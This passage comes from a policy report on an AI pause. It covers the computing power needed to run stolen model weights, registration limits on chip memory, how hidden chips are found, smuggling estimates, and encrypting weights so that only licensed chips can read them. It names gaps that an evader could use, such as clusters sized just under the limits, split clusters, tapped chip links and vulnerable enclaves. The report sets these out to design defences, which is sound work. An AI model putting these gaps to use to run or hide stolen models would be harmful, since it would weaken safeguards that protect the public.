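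Economy-wide use takes far more computing. At the same rate, replacing the working hours of 100 million employees takes 26 to 53 million H100s. Only a large state outside the agreement could want this, and it could not do so in secret.

| Purpose | H100s, model the size of Large 4 | H100s, 5-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 17 network takeovers a day | 16 | 80 |
| 1,000 attempts a day | 560 | 2,800 |
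| Working hours of 1,000 researchers | 260–530 | 1,300–2,600 |
| Working hours of 100 million employees | 26–53 million | 130–260 million |

All of these figures are scaled up from one simulated attack and could easily be several times too high or too low, but the differences between the rows are much larger than that. A limit on chips can rule out economy-wide use of a stolen model with plenty of room for error, but it has to be extremely tight to stop a criminal gang.

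### Ord's argument that stolen weights are worth less

The numbers in the table would rise if future models needed far more inference for each task. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this would make stolen weights less valuable. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by training them to reason at length before they answer, so that they do better on hard problems when they can use more tokens. Researchers call this inference scaling.

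Ord first made the argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025). Suppose training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, while the inference used per task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights saves the thief the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, a cost that falls about fourfold each year. The thief still has to pay for all the inference, which would make up most of the total cost at anything close to the scale on which people use the leading models. The same chips could also handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once as before.

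The argument depends on developers using the extra inference in deployment, but they can also use it during training. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning, and then repeat the process with the new model. The ability ends up in the weights, so a thief who steals them can use it without the long reasoning.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from games in which it searched through thousands of possible continuations. With that search, the finished program had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without any search, its rating was still 3,055, which is professional level, so someone with a stolen copy could have run it at that level on very little hardware. Ord doubts that this training method will work as well for language models, although he mentions reports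 that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on the output of an earlier one.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version released as a technical report in October, makes a weaker claim, that inference scaling in deployment would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. It makes an exception for thieves who want very good performance on a small number of tasks, such as getting the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon. They can use a lot of inference on each task, and inference scaling gives them more models to choose from, including free ones.

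This exception covers more of the four users than it may seem to. For example, a model with 250 billion active parameters uses 2 × 250 billion = 5 × 10^11 operations for each token it processes. Leaving out the repeated input, one attempt at AISI's network involves about 8 million tokens, or 4 × 10^18 operations. If the model took 10^26 operations to train, the holder would have to make 25 million attempts before inference used as much arithmetic as training did. At 1,000 attempts a day, this would take 68 years, or about eight months if every attempt needed a hundred times as much inference. So a state can end up using more computing for inference than it avoided by stealing the model, but a gang will never get near that amount.

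A pause weakens the argument further, because Ord values stolen weights at the cost of training a similar model, which would be illegal during the pause.

Inference scaling may also make theft easier, because a model that gets more of its ability from long reasoning can have fewer parameters. Copying 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits each over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 4.6 days, while 1.05 trillion takes 23 hours. A developer that caps how much data can leave its data centre would need a much lower cap to protect the smaller model.

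It isn't entirely clear that inference per task is rising in the way Ord assumes. Redwood Research argues that models cost more per task mainly because they now take on longer tasks, and that their cost relative to human labour has not increased. Longer tasks can't be the whole explanation, because costs have also risen on benchmarks whose questions stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that running the leading models on such benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. It associates about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with higher spending on inference. The share was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering.

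### Using more inference in place of training

Someone with plenty of chips might not need to steal a model, because a free one that reasons for longer can match a better one that answers quickly. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines how far extra reasoning can make up for a weaker model. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it on a MIRI fellowship in reply to Ord's separate claim that inference scaling undermines limits on training.

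Ruiloba Portilla grouped published test results by how much computing each model took to train. To answer 70% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, models trained with about 10^25 operations used 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that used 1.6 million. He estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times as much computing at inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to get the same score. But the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, and smaller models usually need less computing per token, so the true factor may be lower than 25.

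Ord's rule of thumb from February gives almost the same rate, with each order of magnitude of inference equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about how far inference can substitute for training. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference, although he accepts that the gains from current methods often level off before that point. Ruiloba Portilla found such a plateau in every period he examined, and models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. His data are limited, and he didn't test what happens when a model makes many attempts and keeps the best.

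These results are evidence against the idea that stolen weights are less useful to someone with few chips. Ord compares a future in which ability comes from training with one in which it comes from inference, but someone designing a backstop has to compare a stolen model with the free models available at the time. If the stolen model took ten times more computing to train than the free one and gives the same answers with a fourteenth of the tokens, a holder with only 16 chips has the most to gain from it. A state with 100,000 chips might manage with the free model.

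### Improving a model without changing its weights

A stolen model can also get better after the theft. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these improvements "non-model gains". Such gains include inference scaling, better software around the model, and access to restricted assets such as classified data.

The software, often called a scaffold, gives a model tools, splits its work into steps and checks the results. Building a good scaffold takes skill and some inference but costs very little compared with training, and once the design is public, anyone can use it. A pause on training would not stop this work. A developer might test its model before the pause and judge it unable to carry out some attack, but three years later a thief might find a scaffold that makes the attack possible.

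Restricted assets, such as secret knowledge of software flaws or weapons design, matter mainly for states. A state could add its own secret knowledge to a stolen model, and the model's developer would never have had the chance to test that combination. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training would have.

All of this also helps people who use open models, which narrows the gap that a backstop can protect. According to Goemans and colleagues, an open model with only 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini by combining many of its own answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

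Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can do. Most of the impressive demonstrations have used models at or near the frontier. One example is Big Sleep, a Google system that was the first AI agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can do dangerous things as freely available models improve, even if the best results still come from the frontier. The objection is a good reason to keep protecting closed weights, but it is not reassuring once they have escaped, because the thief then has a frontier model to build on.

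### The falling price of a fixed ability

The best models have become more expensive to run, but the price of any given level of performance has fallen quickly. Gundlach and colleagues compared benchmark scores from April 2024 to November 2025 with the prices developers and cloud companies charged at the time, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. This makes hardware limits a less reliable backstop, because the most dangerous abilities are likely to be near the top of the range.

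Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also puts the rate at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of them, and eight months later GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at a third of the cost. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 13-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla gets 73-fold for the cost of running a general index of ability, but his result ranges from 27-fold to 32,000-fold depending on how he averages it, so it isn't much use for planning.

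Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. He matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of ability built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimated that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. For the price per completed task, which matters more here, his data "do not establish" any decline. That price may still have fallen, because Zhu had token counts from only one point in time and had to apply them to earlier months. His sample also includes just 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate, and he says his data cannot test that estimate.

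Zhu's more useful finding for a backstop is that the posted prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. The rest of the decline in the price of ability came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price. A thief has only one set of weights, and the price of using a given set barely fell. Posted prices can differ from running costs, so better software may have cut those costs by more than the 7% suggests. Still, much of the fall in the price of ability seems to depend on training new models, which a pause restricts.

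The thief also doesn't benefit from every cause of lower prices. Gundlach and colleagues separate three of them:

- **Competition** pushes down the profit that companies make on each token, which makes no difference to someone running a stolen model on chips of their own.
- **Hardware** gives more computing per dollar, by about 1.3 times a year according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This helps someone who can still buy chips, but not someone whose supply the regime has cut off.
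- **Algorithms** reduce the computing needed for a given result, by about 3 times a year.

Only the last of these lets the same chips do more, and the estimate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 times a year for GPQA Diamond. This estimate includes gains from better training data and distillation as well as from better ways of running an existing model. To get the full gain, the thief would have to distil the stolen model into newer, more efficient ones, which would probably lose some of the model's ability.

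### How long a hundredfold obstacle lasts

Suppose Ord is right and the inference needed for a dangerous task rises a hundredfold, so that a job for 16 chips becomes a job for 1,600. If the number of chips needed then falls by the same factor every year, it returns to 16 after log(100) ÷ log(yearly factor) years. That is two years at a factor of 10 and 2.9 years at a factor of 5.

A pause should slow this down, but nobody knows by how much. The best available guess comes from Rahman, who assumes that hardware would improve by 6% a year and software by 50%. The combined improvement would be a factor of 1.06 × 1.5 = 1.59 a year, and at that rate the hundredfold rise would take 9.9 years.

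| Basis | Yearly factor | Years to cancel a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's recent estimate | 13 | 1.8 |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score, faster estimate | 10 | 2.0 |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score, slower estimate | 5 | 2.9 |
| Algorithms alone | 3 | 4.2 |
| Price per token at constant quality | 1.67 | 9.0 |
| Slower progress under a pause | 1.59 | 9.9 |

Rahman chose his figures for training, after corresponding with the people who wrote the MIRI draft, to work out how long a secret training run could continue before a run started later with better technology would overtake it. Applying them to inference is probably a modest stretch, because *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that training and inference efficiency have improved at similar rates. The 50% figure is also a judgement about how well the regime would work. The MIRI draft aims to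 stop research on better algorithms completely, whereas Rahman thinks a partial slowdown is more realistic.

Only software progress affects a limit written in H100-equivalents, since a faster chip already counts as more H100s. If software improved by 50% a year, the MIRI draft's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents would, after five years, allow work that takes about 120 today, and after ten years, work that takes more than 900. The campaign of 1,000 attempts a day, which now takes 560 H100s, would fit under the limit in just under nine years. If software kept improving threefold a year, it would fit in a little over three.

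## Limiting unregistered chips and finding hidden ones

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents as their registration limit with training in mind. They also wanted to spare hobbyists, few of whom own that many chips. A limit meant to stop a stolen model from running has to restrict how much fast memory anyone can gather without registering.

### Adding a limit on memory

The first version of the MIRI draft used only computing power to define which clusters must register. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the team has since added clusters with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips.

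The change follows from Rahman's work on small clusters, which shows that groups of chips with the same computing power can have very different amounts of memory. The 50 A100s described earlier hold 4,000 GB. Seventeen of Google's TPU v6e chips also count as just under 16 H100-equivalents, but they hold 544 GB.

Rahman proposed the memory limit to make secret training harder. It reduces the largest model that one unregistered site can train from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. He estimates that an evader would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that training a model with 10^25 operations would cost roughly 50% more. An evader with enough money could still overcome these obstacles.

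The memory limit can stop inference on very large models. The 5-trillion-parameter model whose 4-bit version fits on 50 A100s would take up about 1,430 GB even at 2 bits per weight, too much to fit into 1,280 GB. The official version of Kimi K3, at 1,560 GB, would not fit either. Someone could still spread such a model over several sites, but it would run slowly, and it would be a violation because the draft counts chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster.

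However, the new limit does not cover a cluster of 16 H100s. Such a cluster has exactly 1,280 GB of memory, and the definition covers only clusters "greater than" 16 H100-equivalents in computing power or memory. Under the draft, anyone with $500,000 can therefore still run a stolen model the size of Mistral Large 4 without registering.

Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall, perhaps to 8 H100-equivalents. If the memory limit fell in proportion, to 640 GB, the official 4-bit version of Large 4 would still just fit. With the most memory-efficient design considered earlier, the spare memory would hold about 430,000 tokens of context, enough for three agents in the middle of long tasks.

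### What a tighter limit would cover

The table shows how low a memory limit would have to go to keep each version of a model off a single unregistered site. The figures are calculated from the model sizes given earlier and the memory of common equipment.

| Memory limit | H100s allowed | Model that no longer fits | Equipment that has to register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 GB | 16 | 5 trillion parameters, even at 2 bits | Server with eight B200s (about 1,500 GB) |
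| 1,000 GB | 12 | Large 4 at 8 bits | Server with eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
| 600 GB | 7 | Large 4 at 4 bits | Server with eight H100s or A100s (640 GB) |
| 290 GB | 3 | Large 4 at 2 bits | Workstation with four 80 GB cards (320 GB) |
| 30 GB | 0 | A distilled model with 32 billion parameters, at 8 bits | Gaming computer with a 32 GB graphics card |

Rahman expects a limit of 1,280 GB to impose little burden, because research workstations, standard servers with 640 GB and film studios' rendering farms all fall below it. He also writes that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register, which doesn't match the limit he proposes. His example of a standard server is also out of date. By his own figures for Nvidia's GB200 system, each chip has 192 GB and counts as nearly 2.3 H100-equivalents. A server with eight of these chips would exceed both the memory limit and the compute limit,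 so a university department that bought one would have to register it.

Registering chips under the draft brings continuing obligations. Governments must give the coalition the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update this register at least every 90 days. They must announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the coalition certifies their destruction. Inspectors may watch the site continuously, and a small owner may have to move the chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too onerous, since many people already rent chips and use them remotely. It could still be a serious burden for a hospital that keeps patient data on its own premises.

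Inspectors would also have many more sites to visit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that about 3.4 million frontier AI chips belong to smaller companies and unknown owners outside China. If a tenth of these chips are in eight-chip servers at separate sites, a 600 GB limit would add about 42,000 sites to the register. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

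Even a very low limit on high-bandwidth memory would miss the desktop computers and ordinary servers that can run Large 4 slowly. Extending the limit to ordinary memory would cover equipment that companies everywhere use for databases. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

A sensible limit therefore depends on which models the regime most needs to protect. Closed developers could confidentially tell the regime how large their models are and how far they can compress them before quality collapses. If the most dangerous model needs 2,500 GB, the 1,280 GB limit already keeps it off unregistered sites. If it needs 600 GB, the regime has to choose between registering every ordinary AI server and accepting that small groups can run the model. Neither choice addresses a holder who first distils the model into a smaller one.

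The limit should also apply to each owner's total. The draft's rule on networked chips is meant to catch sites that train a model together, since they have to exchange updates. Separate copies of a finished model have nothing to exchange, so the rule could miss them. The campaign of 1,000 attempted attacks a day with a model the size of Large 4 takes 35 groups of 16 H100s, and each group would be within the limit on its own. The draft forbids governments to split up a cluster to avoid registration, but inspectors would have to prove that this was the purpose, which would be harder than proving that one owner has 560 chips.

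### Export rules and the H20

American export controls have had the same trouble with memory. They rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the October 2023 rules replaced an earlier test of how fast chips exchange data with performance density, which is TPP relative to the chip's size. Neither TPP nor performance density measures how much memory a chip has or how quickly the chip can read it.

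Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, to comply with these rules. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has 96 GB of memory against the H100's 80 GB and reads that memory at about 4 TB per second against 3.35. Thirteen H20s count as just under two H100-equivalents in computing power, yet they have 1,248 GB of memory and can read 52 TB per second, nearly the same as 16 H100s. When they run Large 4 at 8 bits for 256 conversations, their ceiling is nearly 13,000 tokens per second, which uses only about a third of their arithmetic capacity.

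The H20's slow arithmetic matters for long prompts. Thirteen H20s would take about eight times as long as 16 H100s to read a new document, so they are a worse choice for agents that constantly open new files than for a chat service. But a limit on computing power alone would let someone keep 106 H20s, with more than 10,000 GB of memory in total, without registering.

The United States closed this gap case by case. In April 2025 it extended its restrictions to the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). By July, officials had assured the company of licences to sell the chip again. In November 2026 the rules still allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 and the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese companies, but The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips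 to China as pressure mounts* reported that Nvidia said it had stopped shipping both. The company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* points out that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. It is still very good at inference, with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 141 GB of memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That many could run roughly 13,000 copies of a 5-trillion-parameter model.

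A US rule released on 16 November 2026 also sets its threshold in arithmetic performance. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), which is about 750 H100s or H200s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule treats the two chips as equal, but 750 H100s can run nine copies of the 5-trillion-parameter model and 750 H200s can run sixteen. A second threshold, in gigabytes of memory, would correct this.

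### How small a site investigators can find

A registration limit works only if the regime can find people who ignore it. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, studied how well the proposed enforcement methods work as the relevant sites get smaller. They concluded that monitoring registered chips and tracking new ones remain feasible, but finding hidden chips becomes intractable.

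Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's data on the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. This is a rough judgement, and they use it only as an upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If the million chips were all H100s, they could run 12,500 copies of the 5-trillion-parameter model.

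A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the world's frontier chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for the largest facilities and relied on public sources.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs a cooling plant that is unusually large for a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of cooling units found on hospitals and hotels. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside.

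The main evidence for a detection floor of 10 MW comes from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its test set and missed all four below that size, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The explanation based on cooling is a better reason to believe in the floor than this test.

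Electricity records offer a second way to search, if the utility cooperates. A steady load of 10 MW stands out, but factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A 0.1 MW site, enough for about 100 H100s, uses about as much electricity as millions of ordinary commercial customers each do in the United States alone.

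The detection floor of 10,000 H100-equivalents is 625 times the registration limit of 16. Most of the harmful uses estimated earlier fall between the two. A campaign of 1,000 attempted attacks a day with the 5-trillion-parameter model takes about 2,800 H100s, which draw 2.8 MW. Matching the working hours of 1,000 researchers takes at most 2,600 H100s. Satellites would probably miss both uses, but they would detect economy-wide use, which takes at least 26 million H100s. That is more than the number of frontier chips in existence, though many of those chips are more powerful than an H100.

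Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. But the figure applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. They say that deliberate concealment has been studied too little and could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Scher and colleagues, who have more confidence in intelligence services, give a similar scale: 100,000 chips are easy to find, 10,000 probably fairly easy, 1,000 uncertain, and fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

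### Finding chips through records and people

Since cameras cannot find small sites, a search has to start from the chips and the people who handle them. A chip registry is the most useful tool, because a missing chip is evidence of a problem even when nobody knows where it has gone. Rahman rates a registry combined with location checks built into the chips as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. But his ratings are for secret training, which needs far more chips than running a single copy of a finished model. If a registry lost track of one chip in a thousand, the missing chips would barely help someone trying to train a frontier model. Out of 20.2 million chips, though, 20,200 would be missing, enough for more than 1,200 groups of 16.

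Registering new chips is relatively easy because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory at scale, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. The draft would have inspectors track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre and halt production wherever they could not track it. The memory factories are an especially good place to start counting for inference, since memory determines which models a group of chips can run. Scher and colleagues note that China is developing its own supply chain, so the list of factories will probably grow.

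If no new chips escape registration, the regime has to search for hidden ones only once, at the start. The hidden stock then shrinks as chips fail, though that could take a long time. Rahman cites Meta's experience of about one hardware failure per 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, about half of the hidden chips would still work after four years of running day and night, even if every failure destroyed a chip. Many failures can be repaired, and chips used sparingly can last much longer.

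Whistleblowers can reveal hidden chips that satellites miss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman expects such programmes to work well against secret training networks because many technicians have to install and maintain the sites, which MIRI numbers in the tens of thousands. Running one stolen model takes only two servers and perhaps two people who trust each other, so there are fewer potential informants. A state with 2,800 hidden chips needs a larger staff, which increases the risk that someone will inform, but it can also threaten the staff's families.

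Short-notice inspections can confirm a suspicion, but they are a poor way to search for hidden chips. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. At that rate, inspectors choosing at random among the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW would visit between one in 560 and one in 1,700 of them each year. To choose where to go, inspectors need a lead such as a tip, a gap in the register or an odd purchase.

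Financial investigators looking for unusual purchases are more likely to notice hardware bought for secret training than hardware bought to run one copy of a model. Rahman estimates that training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on small unregistered sites would take $441 million of hardware, which is hard to buy unnoticed in a market economy. The hardware for one copy of Large 4 costs about a thousandth as much. Monitoring internet traffic would help even less. Rahman considers it nearly useless against secret training, and a model that produces 5,000 tokens a second sends out only about 20 KB of text per second.

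These methods suit different users. Police who can access sales records and search premises have a fair chance of finding a criminal group that buys 16 new H100s. They are much less likely to find the group if it buys chips that predate the registry. Foreign intelligence services have to find a cheating state's chips without that state's help, but they are looking for thousands of chips, which are harder to hide than 16.

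### How many chips smugglers move now

Smuggling to China shows how well chip controls work when people have a strong reason to evade them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimates that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). For 2026, the Institute for Progress assumes that 276,000 chips will be smuggled, or 4% of the chips that American companies planned to produce.

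Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026). Her 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records give her estimate some support. Her *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

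Investigators can document only a small part of chip smuggling. C4ADS, an American non-profit, traced 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, so the true number could be far higher. Criminal cases involve larger sums. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people over the alleged diversion of at least $510 million of servers to China within a few weeks in 2025. According to the indictment, the group showed inspectors replicas in place of the real servers. None of the three has been convicted, but the allegation is a good reason for inspectors to check that the chips they count work.

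Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. Export controls have made chips scarcer and more expensive in China but have not kept them out.

A pause regime would probably lose fewer chips to smugglers than the present controls do, because those controls are largely one country's policy, no international registry supports them, and China has little reason to help enforce them. But if 276,000 chips are 4% of production, total production is 6.9 million. To keep a state outside the agreement below the 2,800 chips it needs for 1,000 attempted attacks a day, the regime would have to hold smuggling to no more than 0.04% of one year's production, a hundredth of the assumed rate. That calculation ignores the chips the state already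 has. Scher and colleagues make the same point about old chips, that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, not on their share of the total.

Smuggled chips would also complicate the first registration. Their owners broke American law to get them and may fear losing them if they come forward. To get a complete register, an agreement should probably promise not to punish owners who declare their chips by the deadline or confiscate those chips, even though this rewards the smugglers.

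### What states can do when they find a site

Inside a member state, the government can seize the chips, move them to a declared data centre or shut them down under inspection. It does not have to prove what they were running, because an unregistered cluster above the limit is itself a violation. This is an advantage of hardware rules, since a suspect can delete a model in seconds. But a group running a stolen model on 16 H100s is below the limit and has broken no chip rule, so states also need laws against possessing escaped weights, and police need grounds for a search.

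Inspectors need to find hidden chips faster when the chips are running a stolen model than when they are training a new one. Stopping an illegal training run halfway leaves the developer with an unfinished model, but a site that has run a stolen model for four months at 1,000 attempted attacks a day has already made about 120,000 attempts when inspectors shut it down. A few days may be enough for the model to help someone with a pathogen, and no inspection system works that fast. Seizing the chips also does not recover the weights. Investigators have to search the site's storage and network records for other copies, and they should assume that at least one exists.

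If a government refuses to act against a site on its territory, the draft provides for diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. Members would also deny chips and chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement, and could stop them from renting chips in member states. The American rule of November 2026 is a milder version of this approach. Because of the risk of diversion, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. The Vanguard USA reports that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, and that the Commerce Department could add companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

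Sanctions take months or years to work, and a state that already has its chips can keep running a stolen model in the meantime. The draft allows members, as a last resort, to disrupt dangerous AI development by other means, which could include force. This provision is meant for a project that might lead to human extinction. Governments would find it much harder to justify attacking a data centre that runs an existing model, especially when the owner can load another copy somewhere else the next day.

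## Encrypting weights so that only licensed chips can read them

Seizing chips leaves other copies of a stolen model intact, but encryption could make those copies useless. If the developer encrypts the weights and only approved chips can get the key, a thief can't run the model on any other chip, including the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets anyone own. This protection is limited because the weights must be decrypted somewhere for the model to run.

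OpenAI's May 2024 blog post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for AI chips that can prove they are genuine, and for weights to stay encrypted until they reach those chips. It also proposed that each chip have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt a model for particular chips or groups of chips. OpenAI called the technology "nascent" and its success "far from given". A year later, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs described in detail how such a system could work.

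### How a chip gets the key

Modern encryption scrambles a file with a key, typically a random number of 256 bits. There are 2^256, or about 10^77, possible keys. If each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world could try a trillion keys a second, trying them all would take about 10^50 years. More hardware therefore doesn't help a thief who has only the encrypted file, and security depends on who can get the key.

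Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design. With a check for licensed chips added at step 5, it works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights with a data key, and encrypts the data key with a master key. A key service, which is a heavily guarded computer, holds the master key and never gives it out. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
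2. At the factory, the maker gives each chip a private key of its own. The chip can sign messages with this key, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without extracting the key.
3. When a server starts, its hardware computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. Changing any of the software changes the fingerprint.
4. The server opens a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps data encrypted to everyone outside it, including the machine's owner. The environment generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip then signs a document containing the software's fingerprint and the new public key. This is remote attestation.
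5. The key service checks that the signature is valid, the software is on its approved list and the chip is on its list of licensed chips. If so, it encrypts the data key with the new public key and sends it back. Only the environment that generated the pair can decrypt it.
6. The environment copies in the encrypted weights, decrypts them and starts answering requests. The readable weights never leave it.

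The program that handles the last step can be small, because it only has to load and run a model. It contains no secrets, so all the parties can inspect its source code. They can also compile the code themselves and check that the result matches the program on the server, so nobody has to trust whoever built it.

AI chips complicate the procedure because they are separate from a server's main processor. If both have protected environments, the main processor can decrypt the weights, re-encrypt them for the AI chip and send them to it. According to a 2026 presentation by Nutanix, a cloud software company, Nvidia's H100 and H200 have memory that only the chip can read, encrypted traffic to the main processor, and a signing key from the factory. These chips do not encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between chips in the same server. A model that needs 16 H100s constantly sends intermediate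 results over such links. Someone who tapped the links would not see the weights directly, but could in principle reconstruct some of the weights from enough matching inputs and outputs. Nvidia advertises its next generation, Blackwell, as protecting these links too.

The developer has to keep the lists up to date. When someone finds a flaw in the loading program, the key service must stop accepting the old version. Otherwise an attacker can install that version, pass every check and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Removing a chip from the list only stops future releases of the key, so a chip that has already loaded the model can keep running it until someone restarts the server.

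### Which thefts this defeats

| What the thief reaches | What the thief gets | Can the thief run the model elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage or backups of the encrypted weights | Encrypted file | No, unless the key leaks later |
| Network traffic during a key release | Data key, encrypted for one environment | No |
| The server's operating system | Encrypted file and a way to send the model requests | No, but the thief can use it on that server |
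| A licensed server, physically removed | Genuine chips and perhaps the encrypted file | Only if the key service still trusts the chips |
| A flaw in the loading program | Possibly the readable weights | Yes |
| A licensed chip's private key | The ability to imitate that chip | Yes, with the encrypted file |
| An administrator's account at the key service | The ability to release the key | Yes, with the encrypted file |
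| The training cluster | Readable weights | Yes |

The first three rows cover much of what an ordinary intruder could reach, such as a badly configured storage account or a hacked server. A criminal group would probably get no further. The most capable state agencies could target any row in the table and would presumably choose the weakest.

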